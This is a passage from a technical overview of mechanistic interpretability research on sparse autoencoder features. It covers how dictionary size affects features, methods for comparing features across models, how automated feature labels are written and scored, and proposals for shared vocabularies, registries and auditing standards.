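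Testing every combination of latents would take too long, so Leask and colleagues classified them by cosine similarity. They called a latent in the larger SAE novel if its best match in the smaller one had a cosine similarity below 0.7, and a reconstruction latent otherwise. Adding novel latents to the smaller SAE usually reduced its reconstruction error, and adding reconstruction latents usually increased it. They could turn a GPT-2 SAE with 768 latents into one with 1,536 by adding the novel latents and then swapping groups of the smaller SAE's latents for the matching reconstruction latents. They repeated this up to 12,288 latents, and reconstruction improved on average at each stage.

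The smallest dictionary was incomplete. Of the 1,536 latents in the next largest, 657 had no close match in the smallest. One of these latents fired on "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller dictionary had cosine similarities to it of only about 0.3. The smaller SAE also made unusually large errors on text where that latent fired, so it was missing the information rather than representing it with a broader latent.

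For Gemma 2 2B, a cut-off of 0.4 separated the two groups better than 0.7. In dictionaries of 16,384 latents, 0.7 in GPT-2's 768 dimensions and 0.4 in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions are both about 4.4 times the chance level. This may be a coincidence. Leask and colleagues chose the cut-offs according to which latents reduced the error, and their GPT-2 dictionaries had various sizes. The comparison still illustrates why a cut-off chosen for one model may not suit another.

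### Is "Einstein" one feature?

To test whether latents can be broken down further, Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the 49,152 decoder directions of a GPT-2 SAE. The meta-SAE learned to reconstruct each direction from about four of its 2,304 meta-latents. It broke the direction for "Einstein" down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E.

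Many of the combinations made sense. Leask and colleagues gave a language model the descriptions of the meta-latents in one combination and asked it which of five latents they belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The meta-latents also resembled the latents of a small SAE trained directly on GPT-2's activations. A large dictionary therefore seems to contain combinations of the units in a smaller one, like the combined latents for coloured shapes.

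However, the meta-SAE explained only about 55% of the variance in the directions, so much of "Einstein" may not be made up of the features on the list. Absorption would also produce such combinations. A meta-SAE could correctly split an absorbing "dog" latent into "dog" and "animal" even if the model has a separate feature for each. The experiment is good evidence that SAE latents are not atomic, but much weaker evidence that the model has no atomic features.

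Leask and colleagues are themselves unsure whether canonical units exist. They recommend trying several dictionary sizes and choosing the one that suits the task.

### The case for a stable core

In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, published in October 2026, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg argue that atomic features may exist after all and that SAEs of different sizes find different numbers of them. They assume that a model's representations are sparse sums of fixed directions. They argue that a dictionary too small to hold all the directions does best by learning the most common ones, and that a larger dictionary should keep these and add rarer ones.

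They express this as a condition on how often a feature occurs. Feature i is active with probability pᵢ, and T(m) is the sum of these probabilities for all features beyond the m most common. A well-trained dictionary of size m must contain feature i if

pᵢ ≥ C · T(m)

for some constant C. Suppose the frequencies fall as 1/i², so that the tenth most common feature is a hundred times rarer than the first. T(m) is then proportional to about 1/m, and the condition holds for roughly the first √(m/C) features. With C = 1, a dictionary of 4,096 latents would be guaranteed to contain only the 64 most common features, although their simulations suggest that the true number can be much larger.

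Peng and colleagues compared SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two models that turn a whole text into one list of numbers. About 70% of the directions in a dictionary of 4,096 had a match in every larger dictionary, where a match means a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Common latents were the most likely to persist. SAEs trained on different collections of text shared 26% to 59% of their directions. With principal component analysis, which finds the directions of greatest variation, at most 15% of directions were shared, and usually almost none.

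They also predicted that a broad feature lost through splitting would return in a large enough dictionary. In one example, an SAE with 512 latents had a latent for words beginning with "a". In an SAE with 2,048 latents, the corresponding latent missed most words beginning with "ab", "ap" or "as", which had their own latents. In the largest dictionaries, a latent for all the words beginning with "a" reappeared.

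The parent latent may have returned in the largest SAEs because they allowed more active latents, rather than because their dictionaries were larger. Peng and colleagues allowed 32 active latents per text in their smallest SAEs and 128 in their two largest, which also recovered hierarchies best. When they gave the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest, the parent latent no longer disappeared at intermediate dictionary sizes. They conclude that splitting may come mainly from allowing too few active latents. This is also relevant to Leask and colleagues' SAEs, in which the number of active latents stayed between 35 and 44 while the dictionary grew 128-fold. Training strongly favors learning combinations when an SAE gains latents but can't use more of them at once.

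The two groups agree that larger dictionaries add features that smaller ones lack. They disagree over whether the latents that persist across dictionary sizes are atomic. Persistence is not enough to show that a latent is atomic, because a common combination of features could persist too. For example, a latent for "red circle" would probably appear at every size if most circles in the data were red. Peng and colleagues' results cover only representations of whole texts, so they may not apply to the single-token activations that Leask and colleagues studied.

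### Comparing two models

Researchers cannot use cosine similarity to compare directions from two models, even if both have 768 dimensions per layer, because the first dimension in one does not correspond to the first dimension in the other.

One solution is to compare when latents fire instead of comparing their directions. Researchers run both models on the same texts, record each latent's activations, and look for pairs with a high correlation. If two latents each fire on 100 of 10,000 tokens and coincide on 80 of them, their correlation is about 0.80 when each is treated as on or off. If the models split text into different tokens, researchers need an extra step, such as comparing activations word by word.

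Chance also affects correlations, especially for rare latents. Suppose a latent in one model and every latent in the other each fire on 5 of 10,000 tokens. Firing together on a single token gives a correlation of about 0.2, and around 40 of 16,384 unrelated latents would do this by chance. The chance level for correlations therefore depends on the amount of text and the firing rates, while for cosines it depends on the width of the layer.

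The choice of text can also make different latents appear to match, as it could with strings made only of brackets. If all the lies in a collection of texts occur in court reports, a latent for lying and a latent for courtroom testimony may fire on the same tokens.

Another solution is to learn a translation between the two spaces. Researchers collect activations from both models on the same texts and fit a matrix M and a constant list c that minimize

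‖M·h_A(x) + c − h_B(x)‖²

added up over the texts, where h_A and h_B are the two models' activations. A direction w in model A then becomes M·w in model B. Researchers can compare it with B's own latents, or add it to B's activations and see whether it has the same effect as w has in A. They can translate a probe or an entire SAE dictionary in the same way, which could spare them from training a new one for every size of model.

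A linear map from model A's activations to model B's needs to be tested on new texts, because a map fitted on too few tokens can match B's activations by chance. If A's activations have 768 dimensions, the map can usually fit B's activations perfectly on up to 768 tokens, even if B's activations are random. The outputs of a map from 768 to 2,304 dimensions span at most 768 dimensions, so the map cannot reproduce features of the larger model that lie outside that subspace. A map in the other direction discards at least 1,536 dimensions, so some features may disappear or merge.

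A map can also fit well simply because both models have to represent the current word. Fitting the same map to a version of model A with random weights would show how much of the fit comes from the words alone.

Model stitching tests a translation between two networks by its effect on behaviour. Researchers run the first layers of one network, translate the resulting activations, and feed them into the later layers of another. Leask and colleagues explain that a small drop in performance suggests the two networks hold similar information in similar forms at that point. Because this is evidence about a whole layer, the translation could omit a rare feature with almost no effect on overall performance. A researcher interested in deception would therefore have to test the feature for deception separately.

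### Crosscoders and universal SAEs

Correlations and translations compare two finished dictionaries. A crosscoder avoids the matching step by learning one list of latents for both models. It computes the latents from both activations together and gives each latent a separate direction in each model:

latents: f = σ(E_A·h_A + E_B·h_B + c)

reconstructions: D_A·f for model A and D_B·f for model B

penalty: λ Σ fᵢ · (length of latent i's direction in A + length of its direction in B)

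Researchers use the lengths of the directions to tell whether the two models share a feature, so the directions do not have length one here. They count a feature as shared if its latent's direction is long in both models, and as specific to one model if the direction's length is close to zero in the other. This looks ideal for comparing a model before and after further training, since the latents specific to the later model should show what the training added.

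But the penalty can make a shared feature look specific to one model. Suppose a feature has strength 1 in model A and 0.15 in model B, and let λ = 0.4. If u and v are the strengths that the crosscoder reconstructs, training minimizes

(u − 1)² + (v − 0.15)² + 0.4·(u + v)

The penalty reduces each strength by λ/2, or 0.2, so the best value of u is 0.8. The same reduction would push v below zero, so v becomes exactly zero. The feature seems to exist only in model A, although model B has it too, at lower strength.

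Strong features can have a different problem. Suppose the crosscoder reconstructs a feature with strength 0.8 in A and 0.6 in B. One shared latent adds a penalty of 0.8 + 0.6 = 1.4, before multiplying by λ. Two separate latents, one for each model, add the same penalty and reconstruct the activations equally well. The loss is the same either way, so training may produce two latents that seem specific to different models. Using a TopK rule instead of the penalty would help, because the shared version uses one active latent instead of two.

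Researchers can check whether a latent is really specific to one model by testing whether its activations predict the crosscoder's reconstruction error in the other model. In the example with strength 0.15, the activations would predict this error, because the part of B's activation that the crosscoder fails to reconstruct is present exactly when the latent fires. Researchers can also look for a second latent that fires on the same tokens and has its direction in the other model.

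Training a universal SAE favors shared latents more strongly. Each model has its own encoder and decoder, but all the models use the same list of latents. Researchers encode one model's activation and use the resulting latents to reconstruct the activations of all the models. If latent 50 represents Arabic, model A's encoder has to activate it in a way that also helps reconstruct model B's activations. Researchers can test sharing directly by separately encoding each model's activations on the same text and checking whether the same latent activates.

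A universal SAE is biased toward shared features, the opposite of the bias from the crosscoder's penalty. A feature found only in model A improves the reconstruction of A but not of B, so when the number of latents is limited, training may leave it out or merge it with something similar in B. A universal SAE is therefore better suited to finding features that models share than to proving that they share all of them.

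### Weak and strong universality

Universality is the hypothesis that different models learn the same features. Barez and colleagues list it among the field's core hypotheses, along with the Platonic representation hypothesis. Under the second hypothesis, models converge on a shared representation of the world as they improve, even when one model learns from text and another from images.

Weak universality means that two models arrange information in similar ways. For example, "dog" may lie closer to "cat" than to "contract" in both. Researchers can compare these arrangements without translating between the models, because they measure each angle within a single model. Strong universality means that each feature in one model has a counterpart in the other with the same meaning and the same role in the computation.

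The evidence for the weak form is better. According to Ghosh and colleagues, Lan and colleagues found that the spaces spanned by SAE features are similar across language models. Gerasimov and colleagues report that Wang and colleagues also identified matching individual SAE features in language models with different architectures. But these matches fall far short of a complete list, and a match between latents is weak evidence that the models use them in the same way.

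For each text in a collection, a common test of convergence finds the ten nearest neighbours in each model and counts how many the two lists share. The chance level, meaning the agreement expected between unrelated models, is about 10% in a collection of 100 texts and about 1% in a collection of 1,000. Related models also agree less in larger collections, because the nearest neighbours are so similar to each other that small differences decide which ones make the list. Two models might agree that a text about poodles is close to other texts about dogs, but disagree about which ten of 500 such texts are closest. Results from collections of different sizes are therefore hard to compare. Claims that larger models agree more are also hard to assess if the chance level changes with model size.

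Even if the Platonic hypothesis is true, laboratories may not arrive at a common list of features. Two models could represent everything in the same way while their SAEs split those representations into different latents, as happens even when SAEs are trained on the same model. Disagreement between dictionaries is therefore not strong evidence that the models differ.

Retraining an SAE on the same model shows how much agreement to expect between models. Suppose two laboratories find matches for 35% of latents between their models, while two SAEs trained on the first model match on only 45%. If 5% would match by chance, the models achieve (35 − 5) / (45 − 5), or 75%, of the possible agreement above chance. All three percentages have to come from the same measure, such as correlation on the same texts, and from dictionaries of the same size with independent starting weights. Garg's adjustment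 for probes also scales results between a floor and a ceiling.

The same check applies to a single latent. If a laboratory's "deception" latent appears in nine of ten new SAEs trained on its own model but in none of ten trained on the other laboratory's model, the models probably represent deception differently, or only one of them has that feature. If the latent appears in only one of the ten for its own model, its absence from the other model's SAEs is almost no evidence of how the two models differ.

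## How feature labels are written and tested

A latent that reappears in every training run still needs a label. The largest dictionaries contain millions of latents, too many for people to read through, so researchers usually use language models to write the labels and test them.

### The labelling pipeline

Bills and colleagues used this method in 2023, when they had GPT-4 label about 300,000 neurons in GPT-2 XL, a larger version of GPT-2. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, adapted it to SAEs. Their pipeline has three steps:

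- Run the model and its SAE over 10 million tokens of text and record where each latent fires.
- Show a language model, the explainer, 40 passages of 32 tokens on which the latent fires, with the active tokens marked, and ask for a short description.
- Give the description and other passages to a language model acting as the scorer, and test how well it can tell where the latent fires.

There are several ways to do the last step. In simulation, which Bills and colleagues used, the scorer predicts how strongly the latent fires on each token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and real values. In detection, the scorer only judges whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage. In fuzzing, some tokens in each passage are marked, and the scorer judges whether the latent fires on those tokens. Detection and fuzzing cost at most a fifth as much as simulation.

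The scorer is right about half the time when a label is unrelated to the feature. For a dictionary of 131,000 latents from Google's Gemma 2 9B, the median scores were 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, about halfway between chance and a perfect score. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports almost the same medians for its own SAEs.

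A label can do well on one test and badly on another. One label in Paulo and colleagues' study, which began "verbs that link a subject to additional information", scored 0.90 for fuzzing and only 0.43 for detection, because it describes the right kind of word but is too vague about the passages in which the latent fires. When people rated labels, their ratings agreed best with the fuzzing scores.

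### "Dogs" or "golden retrievers"?

A label's score also depends on the test passages. Suppose a latent fires strongly on golden retrievers, weakly on other retrievers, and not at all on other dogs. One laboratory labels it "golden retrievers" and another labels it "dogs". The table shows how many passages a perfect scorer would classify correctly with each label.

| Test passages | Does the latent fire? | Correct with "golden retrievers" | Correct with "dogs" |
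|---|---|---|---|
| 20 strongest activations, all golden retrievers | Yes | 20 | 20 |
| 20 random passages, none about dogs | No | 20 | 20 |
| 20 weak activations, 4 golden retrievers and 16 Labradors | Yes | 4 | 20 |
| 20 near-misses, all poodles and terriers | No | 20 | 0 |

Both labels score 100% on the first two rows. Adding the weak activations lowers "golden retrievers" to 44 out of 60, or 73%, and leaves "dogs" at 100%. Adding the near-misses instead lowers "dogs" to 67% and leaves "golden retrievers" at 100%. On all 80 passages, "golden retrievers" scores higher, 80% to 75%. But if the laboratories use F1 instead of accuracy, "dogs" scores higher, 0.80 to 0.75. The label "retrievers" would have been right on every passage, but the laboratories couldn't learn that from either score.

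Paulo and colleagues test each label on 100 passages spread evenly over the latent's range of activation and 100 passages on which it doesn't fire. Random passages rarely include near-misses, so this test favours broad labels such as "dogs". They suggest taking near-misses from passages that activate similar latents, and cite work showing that many existing labels don't distinguish between similar latents.

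The label also depends on the range of activations given to the explainer. For one latent, the explainer was given only the strongest activations and described the concept of a buffer, as in chemistry or computing. Given passages from the whole range, it added "buff" and the television character Buffy, and the detection score rose from 0.74 to 0.93. For another latent, the strongest activations led to a clear label about food and leftovers, which scored 0.89, while passages from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions and articles, which scored 0.54. A wider sample can therefore correct a label that is too narrow, but it can also cause the explainer to miss a clear pattern.

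### Testing labels on chosen inputs

Researchers can test a label more strictly by writing new inputs that should activate the neuron if the label is right. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) did this for 300 of the GPT-2 XL neurons with simulation scores of at least 0.8. Fewer than 1% of the neurons scored that high. For each label, GPT-3.5 listed 20 matching words or phrases and put them in sentences. Huang and colleagues also searched a large collection of text for passages that activated each neuron and checked whether they matched its label.

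In a test of 300 neurons, the neurons fired on 64% of the inputs that matched their labels (a precision of 0.64). Half of the inputs that activated them did not match the labels (a recall of 0.50). For example, a neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Among these neurons, labels with higher simulation scores were no more accurate.

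A wrong label can easily get a perfect simulation score because the test uses only ten passages, five that activate the neuron most strongly and five chosen at random. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "the years 2000 and 2001". If one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", there is only about a 0.5% chance that any of the five random passages will reveal the mistake. Huang and colleagues' test would reveal it because about half of the inputs written for this label would contain "2001".

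Their test is somewhat harsh because it counts any activation above zero, whereas Bills and colleagues had claimed only that labels scoring above 0.8 explain most of a neuron's strongest activations. The labels were also for neurons, which are often polysemantic, so labels for SAE latents might do better. But someone who wants to know when a neuron or latent fires needs a label that covers weak activations too.

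With real neurons, nobody knows whether a short, correct label exists. *FIND* (Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by using more than 2,000 functions built with known descriptions. Some work on numbers or strings of letters. Others imitate neurons that respond to a concept, or look up facts, such as a country's capital, except when the country is in Asia. The language model Vicuna runs the concept and fact functions by following instructions.

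The best AI agent tested, based on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It often described a function's general behaviour correctly but missed exceptions. It also tended to start with simple words such as "apple" and "dog", which don't help identify a function that responds to arachnids. Giving GPT-4 a few relevant examples at the start raised its success rate on concepts from 56% to 89%.

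To grade a description, Schwettmann and colleagues gave it to another language model with three examples and asked which one fitted. They found that this test separated close descriptions, such as "transportation" and "road transportation", better than asking a language model to compare the descriptions directly. The agent missed a similar distinction when describing a function that responded to road transport. It found that the function returned 0.98 for "car" and "bus" but 0.13 for "train", and still described it as responding to ground transportation vehicles, which would include trains.

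GPT-4 is now an old model, but the newer agents that Khan and colleagues tested on planted circuits also had trouble writing accurate descriptions.

### Accurate labels for untrained networks

Even an accurate label may describe something the network never learned. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) is an updated version of the work on randomly initialized transformers mentioned earlier. The researchers trained SAEs on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. They then labelled 100 latents from each SAE and scored the labels by fuzzing.

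In many settings, especially with the larger models, labels for the random networks scored about as well as labels for the trained ones. Scores fell almost to chance only in a control that gave every occurrence of a word a new random embedding. In the other random networks, a word always starts from the same embedding, so an SAE can learn a latent for that word. A label for that latent, such as "the word 'bank'", is easy to write and passes the test.

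The labels for random networks may therefore be correct about where the latents fire, but the score is not evidence that the latents reflect anything a model learned in training. By contrast, when Paulo and colleagues used an untrained SAE on an ordinary language model, the median fuzzing score was only 0.55. Label scores seem to depend much more on whether the SAE was trained than on whether the model was.

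Heap and colleagues did find that latents in later layers of trained models fired on a wider variety of tokens, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts. Latents in random models fired on only one or a few tokens, even in later layers. A laboratory could therefore report, alongside a latent's label score, how many different tokens activate it.

### Coffee and coffins

In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt examined published labels for SAEs trained on Llama 3.1 8B. Some labels fit their latents well. A layer 18 latent labelled "mentions of coffee and related terms" fired on coffee in English, German and Japanese. But a layer 29 latent labelled "references to coffee" fired on the token "coff", including in "coffin", and a "Morocco" latent fired on "morsel" and "morals".

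Mistakes like these are easy to make because coffee is a much more common topic than coffins. Suppose 1% of the passages that activate the "coff" latent are about coffins. A random sample of 40 passages would include none of these about two-thirds of the time, and the explainer would then have no reason to mention coffins. The label "references to coffee" would correctly describe about 99% of the latent's activations on ordinary text, but none of them on a text about funerals.

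Other latents depended on context in ways their labels did not mention. One labelled "references to drinks, particularly wine and coffee" did not fire on the word "coffee" by itself but did fire on "cup of poison". Another, labelled as being about climate change, was active on almost 97% of all tokens.

The labels were also poor at distinguishing latents from each other. Five latents in layer 18 had labels about coffee, including one for café culture and one for coffee's cultural significance. Ronge and colleagues chose ten terms to fit each label and measured how strongly all five latents responded to them. The latent with the matching label responded most strongly in only two of the five cases. Three latents in different layers shared the label "references to coffee" but fired on different parts of a text and affected the model's output differently.

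The researchers chose these cases as illustrations, so the study doesn't measure how common such errors are. But the cases show that labels alone are not enough to match latents, even within one model.

### How people name features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) asked people to name SAE features from six vision transformers, which process images instead of text. Participants saw the nine images that most strongly activated a feature, heatmaps showing where it fired, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. They wrote a short description and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. In a separate task, participants clicked where they thought a feature would fire in a new image. The analysis included about 13,400 responses from 377 participants across both tasks.

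Colin and colleagues scored the descriptions for plausibility and agreement. Plausibility is the similarity between a description and the image regions that activate the feature, as measured by CLIP, a model trained on images and captions. Agreement is the average similarity between different people's descriptions of the same feature. The table compares three of the six models: ViT-B (trained on labelled images), DINOv2 (trained on unlabelled images) and CLIP.

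| Model | Plausibility (chance is 0.19) | Agreement | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 0.273 | 0.519 | 3.61 |
| CLIP | 0.266 | 0.440 | 3.51 |
| DINOv2 | 0.259 | 0.433 | 3.68 |

People were most confident about DINOv2, although it had the lowest agreement of all six models and the second-lowest plausibility. A feature seeming obvious to one researcher is therefore poor evidence that others would give it the same name. Features that fired on small, well-defined parts of an image were easier to name.

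CLIP was both a judge and one of the models under test, which could have biased the plausibility scores, but Colin and colleagues got similar results with six other judges. A more serious limitation is that participants saw only the strongest activations, so even a name everyone agreed on could be too narrow.

Colin and colleagues also found a flaw in an older test, in which people study example images and then choose which of two new images activates a neuron. When uninformative examples replaced the strongest ones, people still chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, because they could rule out the wrong image. With the original examples, the first model scored higher, at 83% to 80%, but the second gained more over its score with uninformative examples.

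### What activates a latent and what it causes

All these labels describe inputs, but researchers can also label a latent by how the model's output changes when they increase its activation. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that makes the model write words associated with reputation. Its input label scored only 0.6 for detection, because the latent fires on many kinds of text where such a word is likely to come next. "Promotes words about reputation" is a much simpler description than a list of those contexts.

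To score output labels, they have the model continue some passages normally and others with the latent turned up. A language model then estimates how likely the label is as a description of what each text contains too much of:

score = average of log p(label | text with the latent turned up) − average of log p(label | normal text)

If turning up the latent raises the label's probability from 1% to 4% every time, the score is log 4, or about 1.39. A very strong intervention can make a model repeat the same few words, which makes almost any latent easy to label. Paulo and colleagues therefore compare only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same amount.

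Input and output scores had a slight negative correlation in the layer examined most closely, so latents with poor input labels were somewhat more likely to have good output labels. A laboratory that discards every latent with a low detection score may therefore lose some that control what the model writes.

Good input labels are also a poor guide to which parts of a network to change. Huang and colleagues tested this with interchange interventions on tasks such as converting units and naming a country's capital. On most tasks, neurons chosen by their labels and scores did about as well as randomly chosen ones. Neurons whose activity closely tracked the relevant words did much better, so the layers contained useful neurons that the labels did not identify.

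Interventions can sometimes correct an input label. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the "coff" latent, the model wrote "casket" instead of "coffin" in a sentence about a funeral, which confirmed that the latent was not specific to coffee. But the effect can depend on the strength of the intervention. The model normally completed "My favorite sport is" with "baseball". A small increase in a "tennis" latent changed the answer to "soccer", and only a larger one produced "tennis".

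Two laboratories' "deception" labels could differ in this way, with one describing what the model reads and the other what it writes.

### Why laboratories' labels diverge

Laboratories make several other choices that can lead to different labels for the same latent:

- **Corpus.** The text collection determines which latents get a label at all. In the dictionary of 131,000 latents, about 15% never fired on 10 million tokens from one web collection, RedPajama-v2, but only 1% never fired on a sample from the Pile, which was closer to the SAE's training data.
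- **Activation range.** The strongest passages tend to produce narrow labels, and passages from the whole range tend to produce broad ones.
- **Explainer.** A weaker language model may miss a pattern that a stronger one would find.
- **Prompt.** Paulo and colleagues ask for a concise description and forbid lists of possible interpretations, which could make it harder to describe a latent that fires on both coffee and coffins.
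- **Scorer.** A different language model or test can change which labels a laboratory trusts.
- **Level of detail.** One label in Huang and colleagues' study was "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", which leaves unclear whether the neuron should fire on question marks. More than 30% of the GPT-2 XL labels contained the vague phrase "related to".

These choices differ between studies that use the same pipeline. *Group-SAE* (2024) used Gemini 2.0 Flash as both explainer and scorer, took its passages from the Pile, and showed the explainer 10 passages that activated the latent and 10 random ones. Paulo and colleagues used Llama 3.1 70B and showed the explainer 40 activating passages from RedPajama-v2.

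Paulo and colleagues also varied many of these choices on a test set of more than 500 latents, although they used only 100 for the human labels:

| Choice | Median detection score |
|---|---|
| Corpus | RedPajama-v2 0.74, the Pile 0.76 |
| Passages shown | Strongest only 0.72, whole range 0.74 |
| Number of passages | Ten 0.71, forty 0.74 |
| Prompt | Without activation strengths 0.73, with them 0.74 |
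| Explainer | Llama 8B 0.70, Llama 70B 0.74, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.75, human 0.74 |
| Scorer | Llama 8B 0.70, Llama 70B 0.74, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 0.72 |

The differences are small compared with the variation between latents, the middle half of which typically scored between about 0.63 and 0.85. The scores of individual labels may be less stable than these medians. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* labelled single weights rather than latents and scored the labels on several samples of text. In an ordinary Pythia model, barely half of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between weights, and the rest came from the choice of sample. In weight-sparse models, consistent differences accounted for 85–90% of the variation.

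Paulo and colleagues compared only the labels' scores, and labels with different meanings can score similarly. In the retriever example, "golden retrievers" and "dogs" scored 80% and 75% on the full set of 80 passages but led to the same answer on only 44 of them (55%). Laboratories could measure this agreement directly by having a scorer apply both of a latent's labels to the same passages, including weak activations and near-misses, and counting how often the answers match.

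## Shared vocabularies, registries and reporting standards

Laboratories could avoid some of these disagreements by choosing labels from a shared list instead of writing their own. Researchers tried this with image models in 2017, before SAEs became popular.

### A fixed list of visual concepts

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, combined several collections of labelled images in which people had marked most concepts pixel by pixel. They used these to test the units of image networks against 1,197 concepts, including scenes, objects, materials and colours. A unit is a neuron that the network applies at every position in an image. To draw up the list, they had to decide which concepts count as the same, so they merged synonyms, ignored positions such as "left" and "top", and excluded 29 overly general words, such as "machine" for a car. A cat's left front leg therefore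 counts as "cat" and "leg", and no unit can get the label "left leg".

For each unit, they found the activation level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and marked the regions above that level. They then compared these regions with the ones people had labelled, adding up the pixels over all the relevant images:

overlap = pixels in both regions / pixels in either region

If a unit marks 100 pixels, lamps cover 150, and 50 pixels are in both, the overlap is 50/200, or 0.25. A unit counted as a detector if its overlap with some concept was above 0.04, and its label was the concept with the highest overlap.

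This method gives a label the same meaning in every network, because each unit has to pass the same test on the same images. Bau and colleagues could therefore compare networks by counting the different concepts each network's units detected. They found, for example, that a network trained to colour in black-and-white pictures had almost no units for colours.

However, the pass mark is so low that two units with the same label can be very different. If two units each mark 5% of all lamp pixels, with no overlap between them, both score 0.05 and count as lamp detectors. For very common concepts, the pass mark is too high. If a colour covers 20% of all pixels and a unit marks only about 0.5%, even a unit that marks only that colour would score at most 0.005/0.20, or 0.025, and fail.

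Bau and colleagues acknowledge that a unit also scores poorly if its concept is missing from the list. They took units for which people had agreed on a description and asked other people whether the automatic label fitted. In the last of five layers, the automatic labels fitted 71% of the units, compared with 91% for descriptions written by people. In the first layer, the figures were 37% and 82%, which Bau and colleagues attribute to a shortage of suitable colours and textures on the list.

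A gap in the list can also produce a wrong label, because the method picks the closest concept available. For example, it labeled one unit "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines". Other units had no obvious name, such as one that responded to both horses and dogs.

The results also depend on treating neurons as the units. When Bau and colleagues randomly rotated the activations of one layer, the number of concepts detected fell by 80%, although the rotated layer held the same information. A network can therefore represent a concept that this method doesn't find.

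### Proteins and genomes

Biologists had a shared vocabulary before researchers began training language models on proteins. In the Swiss-Prot database, experts annotate proteins with known properties, such as the sites where other molecules bind. *InterPLM* (2024) compared these annotations with SAE latents from a protein language model, which reads sequences of amino acids instead of words. It matched 2,548 latents per layer to Swiss-Prot concepts, but only 46 neurons.

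*InterPLM* presents this difference as strong evidence of superposition. The difference is large, but an SAE usually has many more latents than the layer has neurons, so it has more chances to match a concept. Several latents may also match the same concept. Network Dissection avoided the second problem by counting each concept only once.

The protein study also shows how researchers can use a fixed vocabulary without being limited to it. Some latents fired on proteins that lacked an annotation they should have had, which revealed gaps in the Swiss-Prot database. A benchmark that treated Swiss-Prot as complete would have counted these activations as errors. A language model wrote descriptions of the latents that matched no annotation, and these descriptions predicted well which proteins would strongly activate each latent.

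A match between a feature and a biological concept doesn't prove that the model learned the concept. SAEs could identify individual amino acids even from randomized embeddings, as Heap and colleagues found with words. *InterPLM* concludes that SAEs capture properties of the data as well as of the model, so a registry would need results from a randomized model for comparison.

An established vocabulary doesn't guarantee that researchers will use it to test their methods properly. According to *Genomic Model Research Must Move Beyond Anecdotal Evaluation of Interpretability Methods* (2026), the vast majority of interpretability studies on genomic models use a single method and report only isolated successes. The paper tested several methods on models that predict where transcription factors (proteins that control genes) bind to DNA. The methods often contradicted each other about the same prediction,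 missed known binding patterns and misrepresented how the model had reached its prediction.

The paper recommends that researchers follow the example of clinical trials, which must report adverse events as well as benefits. Researchers could tell that the methods had missed binding patterns only because biologists had already catalogued those patterns. Nobody has a similar catalogue of the ways a language model might represent deception.

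### Addresses and shared benchmarks

Researchers who study language models have registries of latents rather than lists of concepts. Neuronpedia, a public website, has a page for each latent in its collection, with a label and the texts that activate the latent most strongly. The page's address includes the model, the SAE and the latent's number, so researchers can cite a specific latent. But the address doesn't help them find the same feature in another model, or even in a retrained SAE, where the latents are numbered differently.

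SAELens, an open-source library for training SAEs, standardises the SynthSAEBench test. Anyone can load the data by name and version and get exactly the same features, and the library calculates the scores. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso publish a table of results, the trained SAEs and the code, and invite researchers to add new designs.

Researchers can choose their own training settings instead of the recommended ones, and Korznikov and colleagues got a very different ranking using other settings and a different metric. The library also lets researchers change the data, for example by reducing the number of dimensions, but results on changed data are not comparable with the published table.

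Other tools make whole experiments easier to repeat. Bayat Makou, Böge and colleagues (2026) present *MURANO*, a framework that combines the steps of an interpretability study, from loading the model to intervening on it and evaluating the result. They used it to reproduce two established studies. The framework helps a second laboratory check a result on the same model, but it doesn't provide a rule for matching features between models.

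### Proposals for auditing claims

Even peer-reviewed studies can be hard to compare. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) describes two that gave contradictory explanations of the same mechanism. A third study later showed that both were partly right, but that their different methods had made their results incomparable.

Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where researchers would post replications, criticisms and negative results that don't fit into papers, and use them to develop guidelines. The platform would also record which assumptions and experiments each claim depends on. If an assumption proved false, the platform would warn everyone following a claim that depends on it. For example, after Heap and colleagues found that labels for random networks can score well, the platform could have flagged every claim that relied on label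 scores alone.

Their paper includes an imaginary audit of a model that checks patient descriptions for signs of a heart attack. A study claims that certain components do the reasoning, because restoring their activations makes the model more likely to answer "urgent". The auditors find that many of these components have little or no effect on the choice between "urgent" and "not urgent". For example, restoring a component might raise the probability of "urgent" from 20% to 30%, but also raise "not urgent" from 40% to 60%. By the study's measure, this would be a success, even though "not urgent" is still twice as likely.

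Lan and colleagues suggest describing each claim in terms of nodes, edges, interventions and measured outcomes, in a format that software can check, so that claims can be compared across laboratories. But their sample vocabulary favours one side in the dispute over what a feature is. It defines a feature as a component of a high-level causal model with a specific causal role, which would exclude an SAE latent whose effects nobody has tested. They present their definitions only as examples, and the platform has no users yet.

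Barez and colleagues are more specific about what researchers should measure. They propose five dimensions:

- attribution faithfulness, or whether the importance that a method assigns to components matches the effect of intervening on them;
- completeness, or how much of the behaviour the components account for;
- stability, or whether the result holds up with new seeds, different settings and paraphrased inputs;
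- causal validity, or whether the components are necessary and sufficient for the behaviour and specific to it;
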